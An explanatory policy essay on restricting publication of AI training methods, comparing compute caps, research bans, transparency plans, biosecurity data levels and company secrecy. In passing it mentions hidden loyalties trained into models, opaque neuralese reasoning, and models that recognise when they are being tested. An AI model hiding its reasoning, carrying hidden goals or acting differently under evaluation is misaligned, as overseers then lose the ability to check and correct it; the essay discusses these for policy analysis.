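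AGMAI, a group of nine mathematicians that advises on such releases, objected. Infobae's *OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (2026) describes the group as independent of OpenAI and unpaid by it. The day before the announcement, AGMAI had warned AI companies against giving selected experts early access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on interviews by The Verge, AGMAI thought the practice used the reputations of the chosen experts, gave researchers unequal access, and risked biased selection and needless delay. AGMAI then called for the immediate release of the Yang-Mills proof. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked why OpenAI could not publish the material and appoint a group to explain it at the same time.

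The committee said it was satisfied on November 10 and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026) notes that the written proof was still secret then. The committee released the rest on November 25. Douglas, Gross and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay in their statement that day, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026). They argued that a computer can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but experts have to judge whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work. Even so, its members thought that a group applying such a policy should not also set it, and they said they would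 not delay any more releases until physicists had discussed the matter openly.

Woit was not persuaded, writing in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) that OpenAI had already advertised its claims, so a month of secrecy had only kept knowledgeable people from challenging them. After a quick look at the released text, he rejected OpenAI's description of one result as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, because the construction had no Higgs field.

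The committee found faults in private, so limited access can work. The harm Woit described came from combining a public claim with secret evidence. A supporter of a research ban could accept all of this and still hold that publishing a training method is different, since nobody can use a proof about quantum fields to train a cheaper chatbot. The dispute is a bigger problem for someone who would ban publication but let companies continue their research. Companies could then keep claiming advances in AI while the law prevented outsiders from seeing how they had made them.

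### Who holds the knowledge

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (AI Futures Project, 2026) argues that power will increasingly belong to whoever controls the best AI systems. If a few companies have algorithms that nobody else may see, those companies, or the governments that direct them, could gain control over much of the economy. They could also train hidden loyalties into models that other people depend on. A public record of the training would help outsiders detect such loyalties, and published algorithms would help companies in other countries catch up.

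Bostrom offers a simple model of why secrecy favors large organizations. Suppose each researcher discovers any particular key idea at a rate r per year, and an advanced AI requires k such ideas. Within y years, a person working alone finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry). A group of n people who share their results finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore

(q / p)^k

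times as likely as the individual to find all k ideas. If ry is 0.1 and the group has ten members, it is 6.6 times as likely to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely when three are. Publication reduces the number of ideas each group has to find for itself.

Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, and it also supports the case for restricting publication. If enough computing power is already available and only one idea is missing, openness increases the chance that a very small group will be the one to complete a superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues see a similar danger in people with 16 H100s and no research team.

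Supporters of a research ban could also answer that it gives nobody new secrets, so the worry about concentration applies mainly to publication bans and classification, under which someone keeps developing the methods. But the worry remains under the MIRI agreement, because companies that already have efficient private methods would keep them, and others could not legally do the research needed to catch up. The United States and China would also decide together what counts as forbidden research.

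### Plan A: slow the research and publish it

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) presents a scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They limit how fast companies may improve their algorithms, and they require "total research transparency".

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would have companies train models and run experiments only in special data centers. Almost all of their algorithms, code and documentation would be public. Model weights, some training data and a few other details would stay in a database that no person could read directly. Anyone could buy computing time in these centers and experiment on the newest models with the same access as company researchers.

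To make the weights harder to steal, the centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. A description of a new algorithm could get out in a second or so, while a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days.

The project's main argument for openness is that it would improve regulation. Officials would have to decide which algorithms to allow and how much risk to accept, and under today's secrecy the only fully informed experts they could ask would work for the companies they regulate. Openness would also let many more people do alignment research and look for violations. A company planning an illegal training run might learn how a few government auditors work, but it could not predict every analysis the public might run on its records.

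Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. Suppose a company could make its model more capable by letting it reason in neuralese, which would make its reasoning unreadable. Today the company might do so for fear that a competitor will do it first. Under Plan A, it would see any serious attempt by a competitor and would have to share any advantage it gained from its own. The project therefore expects companies to have little reason to start. If audits were private, a company could still hope to keep its advantage, and it would have a motive to persuade officials that the method was safe.

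This partly answers Bostrom, who feared that competitors with the same algorithms would be unable to pause. Under Plan A, the governments would make them all slow down together. But if the agreement collapsed, the competitors would be as closely matched as he feared. Companies would also still have some reason to race while the agreement held, because copying takes time and the first company to use a method would have a short lead.

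The project also acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that the leading companies and parts of the US government would probably oppose the arrangement. The METR employee likes the idea but says it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China.

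### A new paradigm cannot be recalled

The most serious drawback of Plan A is that covert projects could use the published algorithms too. The AI Futures Project compared total transparency with two more closed arrangements and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. It calls the estimates very rough and notes that its staff are not security experts. The last column of the table shows what a covert project would gain if legal research made algorithms 100 times more efficient. The AI Futures Project does not specify a scale for the leaked share. The column is calculated on the assumption that the scale is logarithmic, so a 67% leak gives a gain of 100^0.67, or about 22 times.

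| Arrangement | What may leave the research centers | Share leaked | Covert project's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not model weights | 67% | 22x |
| Filtered transparency | Reviewed reports, the researchers themselves, and weights sent to centers that run models | 47% | 8.7x |
| Algorithmic security | Only weights sent to centers that run models | 14% | 1.9x |

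By these estimates, almost half of the progress would still leak under filtered transparency, because researchers remember what they have learned. Preventing most leaks would mean keeping researchers on site and isolated from the outside world. The project considers such strong secrecy extremely difficult and thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects.

A gain of 22x may be tolerable if covert projects have few chips, but a new paradigm might remove that protection. If a researcher found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, Plan A would make the method public almost immediately, and no government could take it back. Plan A acknowledges this. Its main defense is to prevent such methods from being developed, and it would steer companies toward more compute and toward algorithms that others can't easily copy. But officials would have to recognize a dangerous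 line of research before it succeeded. If they missed it, covert projects would learn of the discovery as soon as officials did.

Some critics of Plan A want to restrict publishing and teaching about the most advanced learning algorithms, and to let only people with security clearance work on them. Defenders of the plan doubt that this would keep the agreement stable. If Chinese and American officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn the algorithms, and each could secretly run them. The critics reply that it is still better for two governments to have the algorithms than for everyone to have them, and that any delay is valuable.

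The AI Futures Project also considers a complete halt to large-scale AI research, which it compares to MIRI's proposal. Halting only large-scale work would leave the risk of a new paradigm, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research.

The harm from open publication therefore depends largely on whether advanced AI will continue to need large computers. The comparison of transformers with LSTMs suggests that much past progress helped mainly at large scale. If so, a covert project with few chips could do little with published research. A new paradigm that needed little compute would change that, and neither side has a good estimate of how likely such a paradigm is.

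## Narrower controls than a ban on publication

If advanced AI continues to need large computers, a government can let anyone publish a better algorithm and control who runs it at scale. Other proposals would restrict a small class of results or bind only a few organizations. Supporters of these narrower controls can accept much of what Scher and colleagues say about steady erosion, sudden jumps and new paradigms, and still think a general ban on efficiency research goes too far.

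### Limits on use

The simplest control is a compute cap that regulators lower each year as efficiency rises, as in Miotti's treaty. This binds developers of large models and leaves everyone else free to do research and publish it. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year and regulators divide a cap of C₀ by h each year, the effective compute they permit after t years is

C₀ × (g / h)^t.

The permitted level stays constant if regulators assume the correct rate. If they assume a rate of 3x a year and the true rate is 6x, the level doubles every year and reaches eight times the original after three years. If the true rate is only 1.6x, the level falls to about a seventh of the original over the same period, and regulators will have outlawed many models that they meant to allow.

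They could look for such mistakes by testing new models. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests independent tests for unexplained gains in capability. If the best legal model keeps improving, the cap is probably falling too slowly. He warns that such results can justify only further investigation, because some models recognize when they are being tested and nobody can predict well how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute and data will be.

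Lowering a compute cap over time can offset steady gains in efficiency until the cap reaches the level of ordinary hardware. A single H100 could perform 10^21 FLOP in under 12 days (with 8-bit numbers and at half capacity), and inspectors can't watch every machine of that size. After a sudden jump in efficiency, developers would benefit until the cap was next lowered. A new paradigm that needed little compute would escape the cap altogether. A supporter could reply that a treaty can be useful without covering everything dangerous. Scher and colleagues mention the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. That reply seems fair for a pause of a few years but weak for a halt of decades.

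A list of approved training methods would deal better with sudden jumps. The MIRI agreement combines such a list with its research ban, but a government could adopt the list alone. A developer who wanted to train a model on monitored chips would first give inspectors the code. Scher suggests automating the review to protect trade secrets. If the code contained a new method relevant to frontier AI, the developer would have to wait while officials tested the method and decided whether to approve it.

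Officials could also lower the cap on training compute by the factor that a new method saves. If a method saved as much as the transformer did, about 7x, officials would legalize it on the same day they lowered the cap from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the best legal model would be roughly as capable as before. The saving may differ between small and large runs, so officials would have to test the method at a realistic scale or leave a margin.

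The list would bind only the operators of monitored chips. Under the MIRI agreement, an unlisted method is evidence that somebody did forbidden research. Without a research ban, the method's inventor would have done nothing wrong and could already have published it. Inspectors would not have to enforce a ban on research, which would be hard because much of the inventing happens on hardware they would struggle to find. Scher notes that about half of the innovations Barnett studied took fewer than eight H100s to develop.

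Developers could still use unlisted methods in hidden data centers. Scher argues that a group with a small secret cluster would want a large one for its final training run, and that under most plausible agreements all the largest clusters would be monitored. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, which supports his argument. But the argument doesn't cover a way to improve an existing model with little compute, or a new paradigm that needs few chips.

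The list would also need a rule for what counts as a new method, because developers constantly adjust their training procedures. If every adjustment needed approval, legal training would become extremely slow, but if small adjustments were exempt, they could add up to a large gain.

### Research that would defeat inspection

A government could also adopt only Article VIII's restriction on decentralized training and on methods of evading the training thresholds. Regulators would describe these techniques and forbid anyone to develop or publish them. Work on better optimizers or network designs would stay legal and public.

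Such a rule would apply to everyone, though far fewer people work on these topics than on efficiency in general. It is meant to keep a compute cap enforceable and doesn't directly cover any of the three risks. Ordinary efficiency gains would still shrink the cluster that a dangerous model needs, so the rule makes sense only with a cap that is lowered over time.

Decentralized training also has peaceful uses. In federated learning, several institutions train one model together without pooling their raw data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a way to detect misuse of dangerous biological data. Regulators could exempt small models, but a technique that lets hospitals cooperate over slow connections might also help someone train a much larger model. Regulators would have to judge whether the technique works at the scale that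 worries them, which is a narrower question than whether it advances AI.

### The example of pathogen data

Biologists have described narrow restrictions in more detail. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed limiting access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" (quoted in Newsmax), similar to the limits scientists already accept on access to personal medical data. They worry that an AI model trained on such pathogen data could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

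*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by some of the same researchers, sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed, with access logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
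| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or evade immunity and treatment | Approved uses, with secure computing |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or better evade immunity | Screening in advance, with secure computing |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The rules would apply only to new data. A scientist would classify a project before collecting data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the detailed rules, and scientists could appeal to a separate body.

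There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model performed poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. When some of Bloomfield's coauthors trained it further on human viruses, it became better at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity. One developer's restraint therefore isn't enough, because outsiders can add the missing data if it is public. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that nobody can withdraw data once it is on the open web.

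A regulator can describe pathogen data by its subject. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that specify the virus family, the property an experiment measures and the amount of data it collects. A scientist can usually tell before starting whether a project measures how well a coronavirus spreads. A training method has no comparable subject, because the same optimizer can train a chatbot, a weather model and a protein model, and its inventor may not know which it will help most until someone tries it at scale.

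Harm from specific data is also easier to trace than harm from a training method. Data on immune escape should mainly help a model predict immune escape, and researchers can test this by training one model with the data and another without it. A better training method may improve almost everything a model does, whether useful or dangerous.

Data is also easier to keep from spreading than a training method. Someone has to produce it in a laboratory, which takes money and skill, and researchers can analyze it on a secure computer without taking a copy. A training method may fit into a paragraph, and another group can discover it independently.

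These differences are smaller than the written definitions suggest. The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing US rules on dangerous biological research for using the same phrase, because it leaves too much to local judgment. They call their levels preliminary and expect the Board to replace them with objective rules. Some models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If that approach works widely, the most dangerous band would be much broader. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers how broad the controls will need to be an open question.

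Restrictions could also cause harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that much early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, including studies of how its spike protein binds to human cells. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using the data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Under the Science article's proposal, expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, but in the case of COVID-19 a panel would have had to recognize the danger within weeks. An AI regulator would face a similar problem if a restricted method turned out to be urgently needed for defense.

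Decentralized training is probably machine learning's closest equivalent to a narrow band of pathogen data, because regulators can describe it by what it allows people to do. General efficiency research is much harder to separate this way.

### Controls on some researchers and not others

Governments could instead review publications from only the few organizations most likely to make an important advance. Scher suggests this for "high-risk organizations", which would include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These organizations would register their research plans with the authorities and submit their results before publishing them. Reviewers, perhaps using automated classifiers, would check whether the work was restricted.

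Scher intends this as a check on compliance with a research ban. Without such a ban, it would amount to a publication ban for a few companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Most academics could therefore publish as before.

Review could keep a sudden advance or a new paradigm from spreading if a declared company discovered it. The company could still use the method itself, and a university group might publish the same idea a month later. Review would change little at companies that already reveal almost nothing about how they train their models. It would mainly affect companies that still publish detailed reports, such as DeepSeek, if their governments took part.

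Reviewers would also have to judge what an idea might lead to, which Scher calls inherently difficult. Reviews might be slow as well. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data, and applicants have little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues would require deadlines and an appeals process, and Scher expects automation to speed up reviews. These measures would reduce the burden on researchers but wouldn't help reviewers recognize important ideas earlier.

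#### Conditions on public funding

A funding agency could make grants conditional on researchers avoiding certain topics or submitting sensitive results for review. Universities would check compliance, and a researcher who broke the rules could lose the grant. The agency may be able to do this without a new law. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how, before legislatures acted, the NIH developed early protections for human research subjects and worked with leading geneticists on rules for genetic engineering.

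Funding conditions don't bind people who don't take the money. The NIH's rules on genetic engineering apply only to institutions that accept its grants, which leaves much of the private sector with voluntary commitments. The gap is larger for AI because private companies do most of the work on frontier models. Funding conditions would do little about steady erosion, but they might do more about new paradigms if academics are the ones exploring them on small computers.

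Money can also draw people away from dangerous work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which helped former Soviet nuclear scientists find peaceful jobs. A grant program for AI researchers could work the same way, though it would have to compete with what AI companies pay.

#### Keeping companies' methods secret

A company could restrict access to its most valuable code and training data, have staff who know the details work in secure offices, and watch for unusual downloads. Governments could set minimum standards for these measures. The standards would bind the company and its employees, but outside researchers could still publish whatever they discovered independently.

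If companies protected their algorithmic secrets well, according to Scher, outsiders could learn only from open research, which might be several months behind the frontier. Secrecy would slow efficiency gains among followers and delay the spread of a sudden advance or new paradigm, but it wouldn't slow the company that already had the method. Scher adds that algorithmic secrets are hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge, and that hidden projects could still make progress after the initial delay.

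The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also proposes that US agencies help companies prevent foreign competitors from distilling their models, since distillation doesn't require access to the training method. Better secrecy would add to the worries that knowledge is concentrated and claims go unchecked. A supporter could combine it with limits on what the companies may train, to keep them from using the secret methods to race ahead.

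#### Voluntary delay and staged publication

Researchers could also agree to delay publication. A laboratory might announce that it had found a more efficient method, share the details with selected safety researchers and governments, and publish them six months later. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof similarly released it in stages. For an AI method, the delay would give regulators time to lower a compute cap or prepare defenses.

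If everyone delayed publication by d years and nobody leaked or rediscovered anything, followers' algorithms would be less efficient by a factor of g^d, where g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. For a six-month delay, that is about 1.7x if efficiency grows 3x a year and 2.4x if it grows 6x. The gap would stay the same size in later years because the delay would not change followers' rate of progress. The delay could slow that rate, however, if researchers needed each published idea to find the next one.

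The best-known precedent is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The guidelines prohibited certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that scientists may accept limits when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. AI companies have stronger commercial reasons to refuse than those biologists did, and a single group that publishes early can end the delay for everyone. A voluntary delay is still easy to try, and it would give warning of sudden advances and new paradigms that participants found.

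### Changing what companies work on

Plan A would keep research open, so it would steer companies toward larger training runs and toward algorithms that others can't easily adopt. A new network design or optimizer spreads as soon as someone describes it. Methods that work only on very large clusters and software designed closely around particular hardware are less useful to a hidden project. Plan A also mentions very large collections of practice tasks for training models.

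The joint US-China agreement would bind the companies. Steering the companies would slow the steady erosion caused by portable advances and leave hidden projects with less to copy. It would do less to address sudden jumps and new paradigms, which officials might not anticipate. Practice tasks can also leak, and Scher includes them among the data that companies should protect.

The approach conflicts with a low compute cap, since the best models would keep improving as companies used more chips. Its defenders can answer that inspectors can count chips and measure electricity but can't see an idea. If some progress will happen anyway, the defenders would prefer the kind that governments can observe and stop.

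The Institute for Progress proposed redirecting AI companies' work only after a warning sign. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research themselves. The institute found the term vague and proposed a version with two steps. The government would first identify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving existing models to more people, building applications like AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), making its models safer, or helping society withstand attacks that use AI.

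This would apply only to frontier companies and would use incentives instead of a ban. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute wants any policy to target only serious and irreversible harms, to impose little burden if the danger proves unlikely, and to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies. It also wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

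In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge companies to publish as openly as they did in 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail. They would not require this by law, and they make an exception for some breakthroughs, especially where foreign companies lack comparable knowledge. The exception is meant to preserve American advantage, so it would not necessarily cover the most dangerous methods.

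The proposal could help with a rapid series of jumps caused by automated research, but it would do little about slower human progress or a new paradigm discovered outside the large companies. The institute has not yet set thresholds or decided whether they should depend on the speed of research or the kind of capability. Progress would be hard to measure. The institute notes that Anthropic's tests suggested faster progress with its recent Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

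The institute thinks concrete thresholds could help people who disagree about the future to compromise. Someone who doubts that automation will ever reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to it in advance. This is a good reason to negotiate early, but the agreement would protect people only if the company or the government noticed in time that automation had crossed the threshold.

### The options compared

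In the table, "partly" means that a control would slow the risk, or would reduce it only among the people it binds.

| Control | Who is bound | Steady erosion | Sudden jumps | New paradigms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling compute cap | Developers of large models | Yes, until ordinary hardware is enough | Only after the next cut | No, if they need little compute | Regulators must estimate an uncertain rate |
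| Approved training methods | Operators of monitored chips | Yes, on monitored chips | Yes, on monitored chips | Only if they need many chips | Hidden clusters can ignore the list |
| Ban on work that defeats verification | Everyone, on a few topics | No, but protects the cap | No, but protects the cap | No | Efficiency gains still shrink the cluster needed |
| Pre-publication review | Declared high-risk organizations | Partly | Partly | Partly | The company keeps and uses the method |
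| Funding conditions | Recipients of public money | Little | Little | Partly | Most frontier research is private |
| Protection of company secrets | Companies and their staff | Partly | Partly | Partly | Ideas are small and easy to remember |
| Voluntary delay | Those who agree | A fixed lag for followers | Early warning | Early warning | One early publication ends the delay |
| Steering toward advances that are hard to copy | Companies under a US-China agreement | Partly | Partly | Only if officials recognize them early | Officials must predict where research leads |
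| Thresholds that shift resources | Frontier companies, through incentives | Little | Partly, if automation causes them | Little | Nobody has set the thresholds |

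## Whether stopping publication would slow frontier AI

The case for pre-publication review, voluntary delay or a legal ban on publishing depends on AI developers learning a lot from each other's papers. If the leading companies invent most of their methods themselves, a ban would barely slow them and would mainly affect less advanced developers. Peter Barnett's list of innovations and experiments by Hans Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT give some idea of where useful methods come from, although neither study examined publication.

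### How much compute an invention takes

Barnett wanted to know whether a compute cap would stop researchers from finding better algorithms. For each of 36 pre-training innovations, he added up the operations used to train every model described in the paper that introduced it, including models that served only for comparison. He also recorded the researchers' hardware capacity, meaning how many operations per second their chips could perform. When a paper left out these details, he sometimes got them from its authors.

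It was necessary to measure both chips and operations because some inventions take many chips but few operations. A quarter of the 36 inventions took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways to do the same arithmetic, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. But testing a method for sharing work among thousands of chips still requires a large cluster.

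The table converts hardware capacity into H100-equivalents, each with the computing power of one H100.

| Innovation | Purpose | Inventors | Total operations | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | Company | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
| AdamW (2017) | Optimizer | University | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Better use of chip memory | University | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
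| ZeRO (2019) | Training across many chips | Company | Negligible | 50 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | Balance of model size and data | Company | 1.1 × 10^23 | Unknown |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Network design | Company | 1.6 × 10^23 | Unknown |

Barnett then estimated what share of the innovations compute caps at various levels would have ruled out. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Training GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in a day and a half on the MIRI drafters' assumptions. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

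The two caps rule out different innovations, however. ZeRO, for example, meets the cap on operations but exceeds the cap on hardware. Of the 36 innovations, 11 or 12 meet both caps, so imposing both would have blocked about two-thirds of the list.

Developing new algorithms has also become more expensive. Among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the number of operations used to develop one grew about 2.5x a year and the amount of hardware about 2.1x, while computing power per dollar improved only 1.3x a year. All eight innovations from 2024 took more than 10^21 FLOP, and a typical one took about 10^23, or three months on 16 H100s. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress, although they would be well below what frontier developers used in 2025. His finding that half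 of the past decade's innovations needed little compute is therefore a less reliable guide to the next decade.

Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed a method still worked in larger models, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers under a compute cap would probably use less by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones sooner and choosing topics that need less compute. Barnett also left out post-training and everything that closed companies kept to themselves. He counted every innovation equally, whether it saved a few percent or changed the field.

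### Which ideas pay off only at large scale

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and his colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM design, predicted a total of 21.7x, but the innovations together gave only 7.9x. Adding published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, still left the total for small models below 100x, compared with the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same period.

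Most of the difference seems to come from scale. When the MIT researchers extrapolated to a training run of about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla paper's advice on balancing model size against data accounted for most of this gain. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency by about 20x, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

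The largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and small errors in the measured trend would change the extrapolated total considerably. A better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training, which may behave differently.

The researchers suggest that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. This seems to contradict Barnett, but the transformer shows how both can be right. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips, well within either of Barnett's caps. A strict cap would not have stopped them from inventing it, but it would have kept everyone from getting most of the benefit, and perhaps from noticing how large that benefit was. The MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP is too high to have had this effect on the transformer. It could only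 hide advances whose value appears in runs above the cap.

Barnett's result is encouraging for academics working alone, because seven of the 36 innovations he studied came from universities, and five of those took less than three H100s. Gundlach's result is less encouraging, because academics' small models gain little from other people's advances, and academics can't show that their own ideas will matter at scale. They contribute to frontier AI mainly by publishing their ideas so that someone with more chips can try them.

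Scher cites engineers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in larger ones. A laboratory therefore needs compute to test ideas as well as a supply of them. A large laboratory can run those tests, and a publication ban would restrict only its supply of ideas. Whether that matters depends on how many of its ideas come from outside.

### What the leading companies already withhold

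Barnett's list can't be used to tell whether stopping publication would slow closed companies, which already leave most details out of their technical reports. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the removals as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown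 Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that most research happens inside the frontier laboratories.

McCandlish has an interest in presenting Anthropic's secrets as valuable and its secrecy as responsible. Still, if he is right about where the research happens, a ban would stop the leading companies from publishing research that they have already largely stopped publishing.

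Companies can also keep the details of a method secret when the general idea is public. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses "recurrent depth", which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly instead of writing out every step of reasoning in words. Olson, in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma*, notes that academics had studied this kind of reasoning, called neuralese, for years. The broad idea was public, but outsiders lacked evidence that it was worth using in a frontier model until press reports on Astra provided some.

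### How long a secret lasts

Nobody seems to have systematically measured how much withholding research slows competitors, but some cases suggest a delay of months rather than years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025 and published a description of the training. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, competitors knew what to look for.

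A ban on publishing papers would also not stop researchers from taking what they know to new employers. In 2026, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Google αναδιοργανώνει την ηγεσία της στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* describes a wider wave of departures to competitors and start-ups.

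Training methods can also reach competitors through theft and accidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #162* reports that the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked in spring 2026. In October, according to *AI #192*, security testers got into Anthropic's internal messaging system through flaws in other companies' software. Neither incident is known to have given a competitor a training method, but a hostile intruder in the messaging system might have read discussions of one. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *lock down the labs*, from Situational Awareness, argues that foreign competitors could obtain American laboratories' secrets so easily that the laboratories in San Francisco and London would in effect be China's leading ones.

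Some know-how probably stays secret for longer. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, which would be surprising if every useful trick spread within months. A company can also match a competitor's performance without learning its methods, by using more chips or distilling the competitor's models, so similar scores don't prove that the methods spread.

### AI as a source of algorithms

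AI systems may become another source of new methods, both for companies that withhold their work and for those trying to catch up. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed.

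METR's more independent assessment concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with much uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. Staff told METR that AI helped mostly by assisting researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

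METR also warns that its measure may overstate the real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. This may explain why Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration as of August.

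Experts disagree about how much AI will accelerate AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Scher notes that researchers disagree about how much a shortage of compute for experiments would slow automated research.

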